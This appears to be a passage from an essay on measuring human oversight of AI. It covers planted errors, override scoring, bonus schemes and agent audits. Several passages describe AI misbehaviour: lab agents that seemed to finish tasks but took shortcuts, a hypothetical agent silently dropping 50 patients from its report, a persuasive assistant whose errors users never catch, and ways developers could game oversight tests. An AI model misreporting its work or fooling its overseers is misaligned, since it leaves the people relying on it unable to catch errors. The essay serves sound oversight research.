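An evaluator could make judgement matter more by including unreliable facts. For example, the sheet might include a confused relative's mistaken account of which medicines the patient takes, and the person would have to decide whether to believe it. But if the signs of confusion are also written on the sheet, a capable AI may judge them as well as the person does. A better test would use knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as how ill the patient looks, though this is difficult to reproduce for hundreds of participants.

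A developer can score well on private-information tasks by training the AI to ask good questions, which supporters of team scores want. The developer can also score well by making the AI ask 40 questions before every case, so that some of the answers contain the useful facts. Counting the person's time against the score would discourage this, but it would also discourage useful questions that take a long time to answer.

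### Showing people more of the AI's mistakes

If an AI errs on 1% of cases, an evaluator needs about 10,000 ordinary cases to see 100 errors. An evaluator who already knows which cases the AI gets wrong can build a 200-case test from 100 of its errors and 100 of its right answers. On that test, a person who corrects half of the errors and keeps all the right answers scores 75%, while a person who approves everything scores 50%.

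People may check harder during a test if the AI makes more errors there than it does at work. In the simplest effort model, with a reward of 1, a person chooses effort of 0.01 when the AI errs on 1% of cases and 0.5 when it errs on half. If people notice how often the AI is wrong in the test, the result probably overstates how many errors they catch at work. Planted errors avoid this problem if the employer keeps using them at the same rate in everyday work.

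An evaluator might also score overrides, the cases where people reject the AI's answer, by adding a point for each right one and subtracting a point for each wrong one. On ordinary cases, if people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, the total divided by the number of cases is then T − A. A developer can raise this score by making the AI less accurate on its own.

If the test includes enough AI errors, the evaluator can instead score people by the share of the AI's errors they correct minus the share of its right answers they change to wrong ones. A person who approves everything scores zero. In the bleeding-risk task, clinicians corrected 49% of the AI's errors and changed roughly 17% of its right answers to wrong ones, so they would score about 32 points. Yet their team did worse than the AI alone, because the AI's right answers were about five times as common as its errors.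 This score suits a hospital that cares most about catching the AI's errors, but not one that wants as few mistakes as possible. The evaluator also has to choose the errors, because a developer could raise the score by choosing absurd ones.

### Paying people to think for themselves

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether pay can reduce overreliance on AI. In the experiment, 180 people classified distorted pictures with advice from an AI. Of the 30 pictures, people had previously done better than the AI on ten, worse on ten and about equally well on ten. Participants could accept the AI's answer or classify the picture themselves. The researchers compared three pay schemes, each with a maximum of £1.80.

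| Pay scheme | For each right answer | Extra for choosing to solve and being right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6p | Nothing |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 3p on every picture |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p on pictures where the AI's confidence was low |

The targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved the teams' performance, but the fixed bonus led some people to give worse answers to get the extra money.

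A model in the same paper suggests why a badly chosen bonus can backfire. It extends Bansal and colleagues' rule for when people accept advice by adding a bonus, θ, for solving a case correctly. The reward for a right answer is γ, and β and λ are again the penalty for a wrong answer and the cost of solving the case. A person who is right with probability P_H accepts the AI's answer if its chance of being right, P_AI, satisfies

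P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ·P_H − λ)/(γ + β).

Suppose γ and β are both 1, λ is 0.5, and the person is right 80% of the time. Without a bonus, the threshold is 55%, as before. A bonus of 0.625 raises the threshold to 80%, so the person accepts only when the AI is at least as accurate as they are. But a bonus of 1 raises it to 95%, so the person replaces AI answers that have a 90% chance of being right with their own, which have an 80% chance.

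The right bonus, λ/P_H, depends on how hard each case is for the person, so a fixed bonus will be too large on some cases and too small on others. The targeted scheme avoided the worst of this by giving no bonus where the AI was confident, but it therefore gave no bonus for catching the AI's confident mistakes, which people may be least likely to question.

It is also hard to tell whether someone solved a case independently. The experiment paid the bonus even if the participant's answer matched the AI's. A person who can see the AI's answer could therefore choose to solve the case, but just copy that answer and collect the bonus. Paying only for right answers that differ from the AI's would prevent this, but people who carefully checked the AI's answer and found it right would earn nothing extra, and with a good AI that is the result of most careful checks.

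### Checking an agent's work

The designs so far mostly ask people to check a single answer. AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions with other software, give people much more to check. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) examines what checking their work requires, based partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The laboratory tests agents on routine research tasks, such as running an analysis or making a plot. Agents sometimes seemed to have finished a task, but closer review showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data.

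A person who saw only the finished plot might have no reason to reject it. Passi and Singh argue that to oversee a system effectively, people must know what it can do, see enough of its actions, have real control over it, and be able to intervene in time. They also argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because people become complacent, which fits the effort model.

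A test of agent oversight should include errors in how the agent did the work, as well as errors in its result. An evaluator could have an agent drop 50 patients from a dataset without mentioning it in the report, then see whether the person overseeing the agent finds out before using the analysis. This takes more preparation than changing one answer, because every later step has to be consistent with the missing patients. The agent's log also has to show the deletion, or people would be tested on an error they couldn't see.

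The evaluator should record how much time people had, what they could see and whether they had the authority to stop the agent. If a manager expects 60 reviews an hour, approving almost everything may be the only way to keep up. Passi and Singh warn that people in this position can become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Their fieldwork can show how oversight fails, but it can't measure how often that happens.

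A developer could exploit a test that gives credit for making an agent's actions visible. For example, the agent could produce a complete 3,000-line log where line 1,742 shows that patients are missing. Measuring whether people find the error within a realistic time would be harder to game than checking whether the log exists.

### Do several measures work better together?

The benchmark that Kulveit and colleagues propose combines several of these ideas. Participants would work on real issues, such as bug reports, from open-source projects on GitHub. There would be four conditions: people alone, AI alone, people and AI working at the same time, and people and AI working at different times. The evaluators would measure:

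- how many issues each group resolves, and the quality of the code, judged by test coverage and whether reviewers accept it
- how long the work takes
- how often people accept or override the AI's suggestions, and how often they are right to do so
- how well people solve separate problems without AI before and after the session

With a strong AI, people who approve everything could score well on the first two measures. The record of overrides could reveal that they aren't checking, but only if the AI makes enough mistakes during the session. The unaided test might also show that they had learned little. Planting errors and repeating the unaided test months later would make approval without checking easier to detect.

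Kulveit and colleagues would weight the measures differently for different kinds of work. When a person supervises an AI, they would prioritize catching errors and sustaining attention. When a person edits an AI's draft, they would prioritize how much the result improves and how easy the draft is to revise. They haven't run the benchmark, so there is no evidence yet on how well the measures work together.

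How the evaluator combines the measures affects how easily a developer can game them. The persuasive and helpful assistants both had a team score of 90%, but users corrected none of the persuasive assistant's errors and 36% of the helpful one's. If the evaluator adds a tenth of the correction rate to the team score, the helpful assistant gets 93.6 and the persuasive one gets 90. But the persuasive assistant's developer can match that score by raising its accuracy from 90% to 93.6%, while its users still correct none of its errors.

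The evaluator could instead require that people correct at least 30% of the errors, whatever the team score. A more accurate AI then can't make up for people's failure to check. The developer might respond by adding obvious mistakes for people to find. If the evaluator plants the errors instead, the developer might try to make planted errors recognisable. Planting the AI's own past mistakes makes that harder, and making the output easier to check may then take the least effort.

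So several measures move the gaming elsewhere, but they can also make it take more effort. This helps if real improvement ends up taking less effort than any remaining trick. Nobody can be sure of that in advance, and these studies didn't let developers compete over the scores to see which tricks they would find.

Separate minimums also cause good assistants to fail by chance. An assistant that deserves to pass six tests, and has an independent 95% chance of passing each, will pass all six only about 74% of the time. Larger tests reduce this problem but cost more. Lowering the minimums instead makes it easier to get away with approving without checking.
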